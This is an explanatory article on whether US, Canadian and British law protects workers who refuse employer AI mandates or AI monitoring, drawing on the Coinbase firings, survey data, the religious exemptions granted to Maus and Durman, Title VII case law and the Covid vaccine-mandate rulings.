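# Legal protection for workers who refuse AI tools or cognitive augmentation

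## Who refuses AI at work, and what employers may do about it

Employers increasingly tell staff to work with AI assistants or accept monitoring by AI. In a few jobs they also offer cognitive augmentation, which is a drug, device or implant intended to raise attention, memory or alertness above the person's usual level. Some workers refuse, and whether the law should protect them from dismissal, lower pay or worse reviews is a new question. Lawyers mostly approach it by analogy with earlier refusals, such as refusals of vaccines and genetic tests. The question is most pressing in the United States, where employers normally need no reason to dismiss someone.

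### What AI-use mandates look like

An AI-use mandate is an employer's rule that staff must use AI tools. It can be an order, a quota or a criterion in performance reviews. The best-known order came from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company had bought licences for two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and Armstrong heard that getting every engineer to adopt them might take several quarters. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he instead posted a message giving engineers until the end of the week to sign up, and called a Saturday meeting for anyone who had not. Armstrong said that some of those who came had a good reason, such as having just got back from a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired." Engineers did not have to use the tools daily until Coinbase had trained them, so the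 company dismissed people for ignoring an instruction to sign up, before anyone could have measured whether the assistants improved their work.

Other employers set quotas for AI use, measured either in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes and its provider bills for) or in time spent on AI platforms. The Washington Post reported both practices in November 2026, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to make 200 queries a month each.

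Other firms make AI use part of the annual review. The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to win promotion, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Meta bases its performance reviews partly on how much AI an employee uses. For a worker who objects, a review criterion is harder to fight than an order, because nobody issues an ultimatum and the penalty may be a missed promotion.

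Targets for how much staff use AI have proved expensive. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported that by June 2026 AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' use of AI and Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard. But a firm that stops rewarding volume may still prefer people who work with AI. When Coinbase cut 14% of its staff, just under 700 people, in May 2026, Armstrong planned to build small "AI-native pods" around the employees most adept with the technology. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*, Armstrong's reasons for the cuts were a weak crypto market and, chiefly, a wish for fewer layers of management. The article doesn't link any particular job loss to a refusal to use AI. A worker who refused AI and lost their job in such a reorganisation would have trouble proving that the refusal was the reason.

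### How many decline, and why

Few workers are required to use AI so far. In an April 2026 survey of 2,078 US workers, 6% said they had to use it and 2% said they were not allowed to, according to Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026). In June, Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026) found that 4% of 918 workers were required to use it. Many more workers face pressure short of a requirement. Another 26% of the June respondents said that leadership strongly encouraged AI without making it mandatory. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals report pressure to use it.

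The 4% and 6% figures are probably too high. Both surveys recruited through Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer questionnaires, and those members use AI more than most people do. Of the April respondents, 89% had used it for work. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey, drawn from a random panel, in which only half of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year. Even so, 4% of the roughly 160 million working Americans would be more than six million people.

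Avoidance is far more common than compulsion. In the June survey, 26% said they had avoided or refused AI for a task without telling their manager or team, and 10% had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. These figures capture a weak form of refusal, since they include people who willingly use AI for other work. In the June survey, senior leaders were the most likely both to use AI daily (49%) and to have secretly avoided it (40%). Workers who consistently avoid AI are a separate, large group. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, by August 2026 49% of US employees said their organisation had adopted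 AI, but 47% of all employees used it less than a few times a year or never.

The best evidence on motives comes from Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that, among employees who had AI available at work but never used it, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, 43% had concerns about data privacy, security or compliance, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39% did not believe it could help with their work. Infrequent users were nearly as likely to prefer their existing way of working or to worry about privacy, but only 25% had an ethical objection and 22% thought AI would not help. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) notes that some workers in the same data feared replacement or felt unprepared. Across the whole workforce, 18% thought it likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years.

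Omni Calculator offered its respondents a different list of reasons and got a different top answer, pride in doing the work themselves (39%), followed by distrust of AI's accuracy (33%) and the time it takes to fix the output (29%). Some added in their own words that they wanted to keep their skills sharp. The worry about quality has some basis. Bloch, a lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2026), tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up, even in tools built for lawyers. In the April survey, 45% of workers had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI, and the figure was 73% at companies that require AI, according to Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026). Those companies presumably also produce more AI-assisted work to fix, so the gap does not prove that requiring AI lowers quality.

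### Four things a worker can refuse

The Coinbase engineers who never signed up for Copilot refused the tool. A nurse may use the tool but refuse its output, for example by not starting antibiotics after a sepsis alarm because she has examined the patient and judged that there is no infection. A warehouse picker who objects to software that times the gaps between tasks refuses the monitoring. In *Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman* (2026), Goldman told a US House subcommittee that such time-on-task measures can make it difficult or impossible to take a bathroom break. A military pilot who turns down a stimulant before a long night mission refuses a change to his own body or brain.

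People who object to one of these may accept the others, and one rule can provoke several objections. A token quota works only if the firm logs each employee's use, so an engineer who likes the assistant may still resent the logging. The employer's case is strongest on the choice of tool, because employers have always chosen the equipment, and weakest on the worker's body. It is less clear on AI output, since a nurse or doctor holds a personal licence and answers personally for a bad decision. It is also less clear on monitoring, because supervisors have always watched people work, but never so continuously.

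### At-will employment and its exceptions

Employment is at will by default in every US state except Montana, which has required good cause for firing since 1987 once a probationary period ends. Under at-will employment, either side may end the job at any time, and the employer may do so for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction is insubordination. An employer bound by a union contract may have to prove insubordination to an arbitrator, but an at-will employer does not. Being fired for insubordination can still hurt an at-will worker, because states may deny unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs through misconduct.

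American judges also do not weigh whether the instruction was wise, and the evidence on whether employers should require AI use is mixed. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a study by Arvind Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim, who interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Those whose employers required them to use AI felt that their work had lost its meaning. The researchers then spent nearly two years with two almost identical divisions of the law firm, which had the same drafting tool. In one, the manager presented it as a way to work faster. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and gave them training and free time to explore, and they used the tool 58% more. That comparison shows the effect of how managers introduce AI, but not the effect of requiring it. Researchers who worked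 with a large online education company in China found that a period of compulsory use led to lasting adoption, according to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong.

Legislatures and courts have made exceptions to the at-will rule. Some bar employers from penalizing workers for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, age or disability. Others cover protected conduct, such as reporting a safety hazard or concerted activity, in which employees act together over their working conditions, with or without a union.

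The law occasionally protects a refusal itself. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the floor, from which a colleague had fallen to his death less than two weeks before. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the federal regulation that covered them, which protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no less drastic way to avoid it. Courts in most states also forbid employers to fire someone for refusing to break the law, a rule that dates to a 1959 California case about a union employee whose superiors had told him to lie to a legislative committee. That rule would probably protect a clerk who refused an order to paste patients' records into a public chatbot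 in violation of privacy law, but not a clerk who refused to use the chatbot because she found it useless.

Retaliation is a penalty for using a legal right. For example, an employer may not cut an employee's shifts because she asked in good faith for an adjustment for a disability, even if she is not entitled to the adjustment. Such an adjustment, called a reasonable accommodation, is a change to a rule or task that lets someone keep the job despite a disability or a religious conflict. Employers may refuse a change that would cause undue hardship, a threshold that differs between religion and disability, and a worker with a disability must still be able to perform the job's essential functions, or core duties. At least two workers have obtained religious exemptions from AI this way. Workers usually have to request an accommodation to get one, however, and the quarter of workers who avoid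 AI in secret have not done so.

A US worker who simply prefers not to use AI therefore has no general protection. As of December 2026, no federal or state statute appears to grant it. Goldman, a former official of the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, listed what the main workplace statutes cover: discrimination, misclassification, wage theft, interference with organising and unsafe conditions. She urged Congress to add safeguards for disclosure, human oversight of important decisions and checks for bias. All three concern how employers use AI on workers, and state legislators have mostly focused on the same thing. Illinois, for example, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or discharge.

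Enforcement of the existing exceptions has also weakened. A mandate that applies to everyone may still fall hardest on some employees, such as those with poor eyesight. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Goldman testified that the Commission had dismissed every complaint based on disparate impact. Workers can still sue on their own, at their own expense.

### The Canadian contrast

Canada has no at-will rule. An employer there must either show just cause, meaning serious misconduct, or give the employee notice or pay in its place. In HCAMag's *Legal risks of firing employees who refuse to adopt AI tools*, Canadian employment lawyer Michelle McKinnon told employers, "I do not recommend the Coinbase approach." She said that refusing a lawful and reasonable direction without justification can amount to just cause, but that the employer should first ask why the employee refuses. She estimated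 that 99% of cases have a valid or reasonable explanation. The rule must also be clear, and staff must know of it and have had training. Armstrong said Coinbase had not yet held the training, so a Canadian court would probably have found his deadline weak ground for dismissal without notice.

McKinnon expects most disputes to be about constructive dismissal instead. If an AI tool significantly changes how someone works and the employer makes it a condition of the job, the employee may resign and claim constructive dismissal, which means that a court treats the resignation as a dismissal and awards notice pay. A tool that only speeds up the same work would not support the claim. Federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines, can dismiss many of their employees only for specific reasons. McKinnon is one lawyer, and because she advises employers, she may emphasize their legal risks.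 Even so, on her account, most Canadians who decline AI have no right to keep the job on their own terms. An employer can dismiss them if it pays weeks or months of wages, depending largely on length of service.

Whether refusers should have more protection than that depends on what their refusal most resembles. If it is like a religion or a disability, the employer should have to try to accommodate it. If it is like refusing to work on the screen at Whirlpool, the employer should not be able to punish it at all, at least while the worker's reason remains valid. If it is an ordinary refusal to do the job, as Armstrong took it to be, no further protection is due.

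## Two workers excused from AI on religious grounds

In 2026, Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, and David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, became the first American workers known to have obtained religious exemptions from using AI. Durman relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against discrimination at work. It applies to employers with at least 15 employees and since 1972 has required them to accommodate religious practice. Congress added that duty at the urging of Senator Jennings Randolph, whose denomination keeps Saturday as the Sabbath and who wanted to stop employers from firing people over their day of rest.

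### What Maus and Durman asked for

Maus, 34, works for a large technology and entertainment company and is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a liberal denomination. She argued that using AI conflicted with her faith's emphasis on the inherent worth of every person, and she also raised ethical and environmental concerns, according to *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* (Sargeant and VanFleteren, 2026). In May her employer agreed to let her opt out of AI tools, and Business Insider reviewed the email confirming it, according to *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026). Her denomination has no creed, so the exemption rested on her own understanding of what her faith required.

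Durman, 45, edits grant applications and checks that they comply with the rules. He has been a humanist for 30 years, since reading David Hume and the Stoics, and he describes humanism as a system without a god, centred on human well-being and responsibility for one's own choices. The university had not ordered him to use AI, but he told Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, that colleagues and managers were making "mounting suggestions" and that he wanted an exemption before these became a rule. Maus's success had encouraged him. He contacted the American Humanist Association, whose lawyer Alexandria Huiskens helped him write to the university's Office of Equal Opportunity in late August. The office met them in mid-September, discussed the sincerity of his views and approved the request on 25 September.

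His main objection is to what AI does to the person who uses it. He argued that people develop morally by working through situations for themselves, and that handing that work over was "undercutting my ability to be a moral actor" (Dupré, 2026, *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work*). He does not object to autocorrect, because it makes no decisions for him. In a statement released with the association's announcement, he added that generative AI takes away people's livelihoods, damages the environment and steals from artists (Beyer, 2026, *Humanist Secures Workplace Accommodations from Personal AI Use*).

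The university's approval is narrower than Durman's objection, because it excuses him only from personally using AI. His request had named Microsoft's Copilot in Teams, ChatGPT and Claude. According to *A Win for the Human(ist)s* (Yona, 2026), the university may still expect him to attend meetings where others use AI and to submit material through platforms that have it built in. Mollman adds that he may have to work with colleagues who use it. The accommodation therefore gives him no right to refuse AI output or monitoring. If a researcher sends him a grant application that a chatbot drafted, he will probably have to edit it, and software may transcribe what he says in a meeting. The university's spokesperson, Jay Blanton, said that it may review accommodations as technology and job responsibilities change.

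Neither case shows much about what the law requires, because both employers agreed to the requests and no court has ruled. Nugent (2026), in *The right to not use AI at work*, calls the stories "a bit hyped up from a legal perspective" for that reason. Durman's case is the weaker guide because no rule required him to use AI. His job did not yet conflict with his beliefs, so the university could probably have legally refused his request, and it gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Maus's employer gave up more, because software companies put more pressure on engineers to use AI tools than most employers put on any of their staff.

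### The test under Title VII

If either employer had refused the request, a court would have asked whether the worker's belief was sincere and religious, whether it conflicted with a job requirement, and whether accommodating it would cause the employer undue hardship.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission tells employers to assume that a worker's religious objection is sincere unless they have objective evidence that it isn't. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), who advise employers, give an example of such evidence in *Flashpoints In Focus*, in which a worker complains about how long a tool takes to learn and mentions religion only after hearing that the tool is compulsory. They also note that some workers now use AI to draft their requests for religious exemptions. Doing so could cast doubt on a worker's sincerity if the request is to be excused from using AI.

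American law defines religion broadly, partly because of the military draft. The draft statute exempted men who opposed all war because of "religious training and belief", but not those with a "merely personal moral code". In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for a man who left open whether God existed, because his belief held the same place in his life that belief in God holds in a believer's. Five years later the Court sided with Elliott Welsh, who had crossed out the reference to religion on his application form. The Commission applies the same idea to Title VII, which it reads as covering moral or ethical beliefs held with the strength of traditional religious views. Durman had an additional advantage because a 1961 Supreme Court footnote had listed secular humanism among the religions that do not teach a belief in God.

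The Commission does not count social, political and economic philosophies or mere personal preferences as religious beliefs. Sargeant and VanFleteren say that a worker who objects to AI because it "takes jobs" or "destroys the environment" may be voicing a secular policy view. Maus and Durman both used arguments of this kind. An argument that overlaps with politics can still count if it is part of a comprehensive system of religious belief, and both workers could point to one.

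The conflict has to be real as well as sincere. If a worker objects to a chatbot because she mistakenly believes the firm trains it on patients' letters, Solowey and colleagues would say there may be no conflict to accommodate. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* (2026) points out that it is less clear what courts will do when an employer encourages AI without requiring it. Many workers are in that position, and making AI use a criterion in performance reviews falls somewhere between encouraging and requiring it.

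The Supreme Court changed the last part of the test, undue hardship, in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, delivered mail in rural Pennsylvania and refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels that day. It disciplined him repeatedly, and he resigned. Lower courts had long relied on a line in a 1977 Supreme Court case about an airline clerk, which said an employer need not bear "more than a de minimis cost". Under that reading, almost any expense, such as occasional overtime pay for a substitute, could justify refusing an accommodation. The justices unanimously rejected it. An employer must now show that the accommodation would cause "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", given the firm's nature, size and operating costs. Colleagues' annoyance counts only if it affects the running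 of the business, and dislike of the worker's religion does not count at all. The Court did not decide whether Groff should win, but sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the new standard.

### The Pope's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), on the subject of AI. He compared the technology's promoters to the builders of the Tower of Babel and warned of new forms of dehumanization. He also wrote that "a slower pace in adopting AI does not mean opposing progress", which Gizmodo identified as a useful line for workers who want an exemption. The employment lawyer Jonathan Segal thinks some Catholics will inevitably rely on the encyclical, because the Pope raised human dignity as a theological matter.

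Others doubt that the encyclical supports refusal. Leo called AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and did not tell Catholics to avoid it. Michael Naughton, who directs the Center for Catholic Studies at the University of St. Thomas, said that anyone who took the Pope to mean "I don't have to use it" was "probably going down the wrong alley". Naughton thinks Leo was asking whether AI advances or diminishes human agency. Solowey and colleagues also think one can read the encyclical as an ethical framework for using AI.

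Naughton's reading seems better, but it would not decide a Catholic worker's case, because American courts do not ask whether a believer has understood the doctrine correctly. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at an Indiana factory in the 1970s when his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Another Witness at the factory thought the work acceptable, but the Supreme Court held in 1981 that Indiana could not deny Thomas unemployment benefits on that ground, because courts should not decide which of the two understood their faith better. Federal appeals courts have applied the same principle to workers who refused Covid-19 vaccines. A Catholic who sincerely believes that she must not use a chatbot can therefore ask for an exemption, whatever Leo meant.

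The encyclical could still help such a worker show that her objection is religious, and it may prompt requests from people who would not otherwise have thought to ask. Of the two workers exempted in 2026, Maus obtained her exemption before the encyclical appeared, and Durman read parts of it but told Osmonbekov that it did not particularly influence his request.

### The miner and the hand scanner

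By June 2026 no federal appeals court had decided a case about a religious refusal to use AI, according to FordHarrison. The closest decided case, *EEOC v. Consol Energy*, concerned a hand scanner that a coal company installed at a West Virginia mine in 2012 to record miners' attendance. Beverly Butcher, an evangelical Christian who had worked there for almost four decades, believed that using the scanner would give him the Mark of the Beast, which the Book of Revelation associates with followers of the Antichrist. The company gave him a letter in which the scanner's manufacturer argued from Scripture that the mark belongs on the right hand or the forehead, and offered to let him scan his left hand. He refused to scan either hand.

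The company let two workers with injured hands type their identification numbers on a keypad, at no extra cost to itself, but it would not let Butcher do the same. He retired under protest, and the Commission sued on his behalf. A federal jury found for him in 2015, and an appeals court upheld his award of nearly $600,000 in 2017. The judges held that an employer may not reject a request because it thinks the worker's theology is mistaken. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) quotes Michael LeRoy, a law professor who sees the verdict as a warning to employers not to judge whether a worker's religious belief is sincere.

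Several parts of the case would help a worker who refuses AI. Butcher objected to a technology that the company, its supplier and presumably most of the other miners thought harmless, and he won based on his own belief. As with the keypad, an employer that excuses one worker from an AI tool because of a disability will struggle to explain why it cannot excuse another on religious grounds.

But hardship to the employer barely arose in Butcher's case, because the keypad recorded a miner's hours as well as the scanner did. Hardship would probably decide a lawsuit over AI, since writing software by hand may take much longer than writing it with an assistant. Butcher was also refusing to be monitored in a particular way, while Maus and Durman refused a tool that their employers wanted them to work with. Employers have a stronger interest in how people do their jobs than in how they clock in.

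### When an exemption costs too much

Nathaniel Glasser of the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that the Commission lets employers count higher operating costs, lower efficiency and infringements of other employees' rights as hardship. Solowey and colleagues apply this to several jobs. A marketing representative whose department merely encourages AI could probably write her copy another way. But if her job includes republishing material that colleagues made with AI, she may be unable to do the job while avoiding that material. A paralegal who takes four times as long to summarise corporate filings without AI may have no right to do that work unaided.

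The size of the saving and the size of the firm both matter. Suppose an engineer costs her employer $200,000 a year and a coding assistant would save her four hours in a 40-hour week. Exempting her would cost about $20,000 a year. A company with thousands of engineers would have difficulty calling that substantial, while a start-up with four might not. If a better assistant could later save her half the week, the cost would rise to $100,000, and many more employers could refuse. Michael Steinberg, a lawyer who co-wrote *Flashpoints In Focus*, told Bloomberg Government that an accommodation that is reasonable today may not be reasonable for the same employer a year from now. *Flashpoints In Focus* advises employers never to promise an accommodation indefinitely. Blanton's remark about reviews suggests that the University of Kentucky takes a similar view.

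Sargeant and VanFleteren observe that if people did a job successfully before today's AI tools existed, an exempted worker may argue in response that the mandate is a matter of convenience. That argument is good for now, but it will weaken as firms reorganise jobs around AI and cut the staff who used to do the work by hand. Employers also have to produce evidence. Solowey and colleagues warn that calling an exemption inefficient may not be enough, and that employers should try to measure the loss. They add that an employer must not let others quietly skip the tool for non-religious reasons. Many employers would have trouble meeting that condition, since so many workers avoid AI in secret.

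A worker excused from using AI may still be expected to match the output of colleagues who use it. If Maus's colleagues ship twice as much code with AI and her manager grades everyone on code shipped, she could keep her exemption and still lose her bonus. The law firm Ogletree Deakins expects some workers to ask employers to allow for their not using AI in performance metrics too. Those requests will be harder to win, because the employer would then be paying the same for less work. Anyone negotiating an exemption should settle at the start how performance will be measured.

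The Commission has an incentive to take such cases, since in June 2026 it listed religious accommodation among its chair's enforcement priorities. It has also retreated from disparate-impact complaints, so a worker whose religion forbids AI is more likely to get its help than one whom a uniform mandate unintentionally disadvantages.

### The same engineer without a religion

Suppose an employer requires everyone to use a coding assistant, and an engineer refuses in writing. She says she is a Unitarian Universalist, that her faith affirms the worth of every person, and that she cannot use a tool that was built from people's work without their consent and that harms the climate. Her employer should presume she is sincere. Her objection is religious and the mandate conflicts with it, so if the assistant would save her four hours a week, a large company would probably have to let her work without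 it.

Now suppose that she has no religion and writes the same letter without the sentence about her faith. She is just as sincere, the exemption would cost the company the same $20,000, and the people whose work was used to build the assistant are affected no differently. But the employer may treat her letter as a policy opinion, and it can then dismiss her at will. Slides from the law firm Seyfarth (2026) list job losses and environmental damage among secular objections to AI, and idolatry and the Mark of the Beast among religious ones.

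She may still qualify, as Welsh did, but only if she can show that her objection belongs to an ethical outlook that governs the rest of her life. The law therefore favours people with a comprehensive system of belief, whether or not they believe in God, over people with a strong conviction about one thing. In practice it also favours people who know how to describe their convictions in the right terms, and Durman had a lawyer to help him. If an engineer sends the secular letter first and changes her explanation after learning about the rule, her employer can point to the change as evidence of insincerity.

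The usual defence of this distinction is that conscience deserves special weight. On this view, overruling a worker's moral objection makes her choose between her job and her integrity, which is worse than the discomfort of giving up a preferred way of working. According to Mehta's *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work* (2026), Beyer compared Durman's request to conscientious objection in wartime. The comparison helps to explain why a person might refuse despite serious consequences, although Durman was not being asked to kill.

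This argument does not adequately defend the present rule, because it supports protecting conscience, and the engineer without a religion has a conscience too. Critics of religious exemptions, including the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, have made this point for years. Some would extend the protection to every serious moral conviction, while others, including Leiter, are wary of any exemption that shifts burdens onto other people. Extending it would increase the number of claims, because ethical opposition is common among workers who never use the AI available to them. Many of them would probably not call their objection religious, and employers cannot easily tell a settled moral conviction from a dislike of new software.

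Nugent imagines two humanists at the same workplace. One thinks using AI is immoral because it undermines human autonomy, and the other thinks it is immoral not to use AI where it makes people more productive. An employer could let each work as they wish unless they share a task. The example shows why courts avoid ruling on which belief is right and consider the burden each accommodation would place on the employer.

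### Philosophical belief in British law

British law reduces the unfairness by protecting more kinds of belief. Under the Equality Act 2010 an employer may not discriminate because of "any religious or philosophical belief". The leading case concerned Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, who said that he had lost his job because of his views on climate change. In 2009 an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change, and in a resulting moral duty to act, could qualify. The judge set out criteria that tribunals still use:

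- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, and more than an opinion based on the present state of information.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must be cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

A tribunal held in 2020 that ethical veganism meets these criteria, but another held in 2019 that vegetarianism does not. Durman's belief that people must do their own moral thinking would probably pass. A prediction that AI will destroy jobs looks more like an opinion that new data could change. The engineer without a religion would have a fair chance if she argued from a general principle about using other people's work, and she would not need to show that the principle resembled a religion.

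She would get less protection, however. In Britain the duty to make adjustments for an individual covers disability but not belief. She would normally have to claim indirect discrimination and show that the mandate puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage, which is difficult for a lone objector. Her employer could defend the mandate as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as keeping up with competitors. Once she had worked there long enough to qualify, she could also claim unfair dismissal, and the employer would have to show that it had acted reasonably.

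British courts also ask whether the belief was the reason for the refusal. Anna Gray, an employee of the fashion company Mulberry, would not sign an agreement giving the company copyright in work connected with her job, because she feared it might cover the novel and film she was writing. Mulberry dismissed her. She claimed to hold a philosophical belief in people's right to own their creative work, but the Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2019. It found that she had refused in order to protect her own interests, and that the belief had not led to her dismissal. A designer who refuses to use an image generator because it might copy her own drawings could lose for the same reason.

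## Vaccine mandates and the workers who refused

Few American courts have ruled on a worker's refusal of technology, but many have ruled on refusals of Covid-19 vaccines. In 2021 hospitals, fire departments, insurers and other employers told their staff to get vaccinated or lose their jobs. Many fired workers sued. Most claimed wrongful dismissal or denial of a religious accommodation, and some claimed, usually without success, that their employer had treated them as disabled. The early suits mostly failed, but in 2024 workers won several appeals and jury verdicts, according to Law360's *Megan Passarella v. Aspirus, Inc*.

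### The Houston hospital workers

Houston Methodist, a private hospital system in Texas, announced on 1 April 2021 that employees had to get vaccinated or qualify for a medical or religious exemption. Anyone who did neither faced two weeks' unpaid suspension and then dismissal. Jennifer Bridges, a nurse, sued with 116 colleagues, none of whom claimed to have sought an exemption, according to Bricker Graydon's *U.S. District Court dismisses challenge to hospital’s employee vaccine mandate*. Their case tested whether an at-will employee may refuse a medical procedure simply because she does not want it.

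A federal judge, Lynn Hughes, dismissed the suit 15 days after the workers filed it. Texas recognises one narrow exception to at-will employment for people who refuse an order. It comes from 1985, when the state's Supreme Court let a deckhand sue an employer who, he said, had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water, which was a crime. The exception applies only if the act carries criminal penalties, which vaccination does not, and the refusal was the sole reason for the dismissal. Hughes compared the mandate to a change of office or an earlier start time, which an employer may also fire an employee for refusing.

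The workers also argued that the vaccines were experimental, because regulators had authorised them only for emergency use. The federal statute on emergency authorisation provides for telling recipients that they may refuse. In June 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, agreed with Hughes in *Bridges v. Methodist Hospital* (2022) that this provision did not create an exception to at-will employment. On appeal, the workers relied instead on Texas law and executive orders, but the court would not consider arguments they had not made to Hughes. It also declined to send the question to the Texas Supreme Court. The Fifth Circuit's opinion is unpublished and sets no general precedent, so whether Texas should protect people who refuse medical treatment remains partly open.

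More than a hundred people, including Bridges, sued again on constitutional grounds and lost in June 2025. In *Bridges v. Methodist Hospital* (2025), the Fifth Circuit held that a private employer's mandate is not government action, so the Constitution does not restrain it. The court also held that the rule about the option to refuse binds whoever gives the vaccine and does not apply to an employer acting as an employer. One plaintiff, Bob Nevens, said Texas had ordered him to repay his unemployment benefits because he had broken the hospital's policy.

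An employee who declines an AI tool because she finds it useless or distasteful is in the same position as Bridges. In Texas, even a clerk fired for refusing to paste patients' records into a public chatbot would have to show that pasting them was a crime and that the employer had no other reason to fire her. The 2025 ruling suggests that if a state gave patients a right to decline an AI system, that right would probably not help a nurse who declined to work with it, unless the statute also covered employers.

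### Religious belief or medical opinion

Workers could use Title VII only if they showed that their objection was religious. Many had written letters that mixed Scripture with worries about side effects, and the appeals courts disagreed about how to treat those letters.

Megan Passarella was a nurse and Sandra Dottenwhy a pharmacy technician at Aspirus, a hospital system in Wisconsin. Passarella wrote that her body was God's dwelling place and that after prayer she did not feel at peace about the vaccine. She also feared blood clots and heart inflammation. Dottenwhy wrote mainly that the makers had developed the vaccine too quickly, and added that she had prayed for guidance. The trial judge dismissed both cases because neither woman had described a religious belief that would stop her from taking a vaccine she thought safe.

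In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in *Passarella v. Aspirus, Inc.* (2024). The majority held that a case may proceed if the request rests "at least in part" on the worker's religion, even if it turns on secular considerations. Title VII covers "all aspects" of religious belief and practice, they reasoned, and judges could not reliably separate mostly religious requests from slightly religious ones. A request based entirely on safety would still fail. Judge Ilana Rovner dissented because she thought Dottenwhy's objection would have been the same if Dottenwhy had no religion.

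The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, took a similar view two weeks later in *Bazinet v. Beth Israel Lahey Health, Inc.* (2024). Amanda Bazinet, an office manager at a Massachusetts hospital, believed that the vaccines' makers had used cell lines from aborted fetuses and that taking a vaccine would make her complicit in abortion. The hospital replied that she was wrong about how the vaccines were developed and had apparently copied much of her letter from online forms. The court held that a factual mistake does not make a belief less religious. It added that finding words online that match one's beliefs does not prove insincerity, although the hospital could investigate her sincerity later. Solowey and colleagues suggested that there may be nothing to accommodate if a worker is mistaken about how a chatbot works. After *Bazinet*, an employer in New England would take a risk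 by rejecting a request solely for that reason.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, ruled the other way in September 2025. Sherry Detwiler was a privacy officer at an Oregon hospital, which excused her from the vaccine on condition that she take a weekly nasal swab test. She refused because the swabs had been dipped in ethylene oxide, which she had read causes cancer, and her faith required her to protect her body as a temple of the Holy Spirit. She offered to take saliva tests or work from home. The hospital rejected both and later fired her.

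In *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2025), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against Detwiler. They accepted that her belief about her body was religious, but said her objection depended on a separate belief, formed by reading medical research, that the swab was dangerous. They compared her to a woman whose faith tells her to exercise every day and who has read that mornings are best. That woman's religion would not excuse her from early meetings. The majority feared that otherwise any worker could turn a preference into a right by mentioning prayer.

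In the Ninth Circuit's *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2026), Judge Lawrence VanDyke objected that almost every religious act combines a general principle with a view of the facts, so the test would let judges reward the views they found sensible. The full court declined to rehear the case in April 2026, but eight judges joined one or both of the dissents. VanDyke's point is strong, because Bazinet's objection also depended on a factual claim, about fetal cells, and the Ninth Circuit majority treated that kind of objection as properly religious.

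The disagreement matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington, where many software companies have their headquarters. A worker there might refuse AI because her faith teaches care for creation and she has read that data centres damage the climate. Like Detwiler, she would be combining a broad religious principle with a conclusion from her own reading, and a judge could dismiss her case before she had gathered any evidence. Her case would be stronger if she said that her faith forbids profiting from theft and that the tool's makers trained it on stolen work. That objection resembles the one about fetal cells, since both concern complicity in a past wrong. In Boston or Chicago, either objection would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

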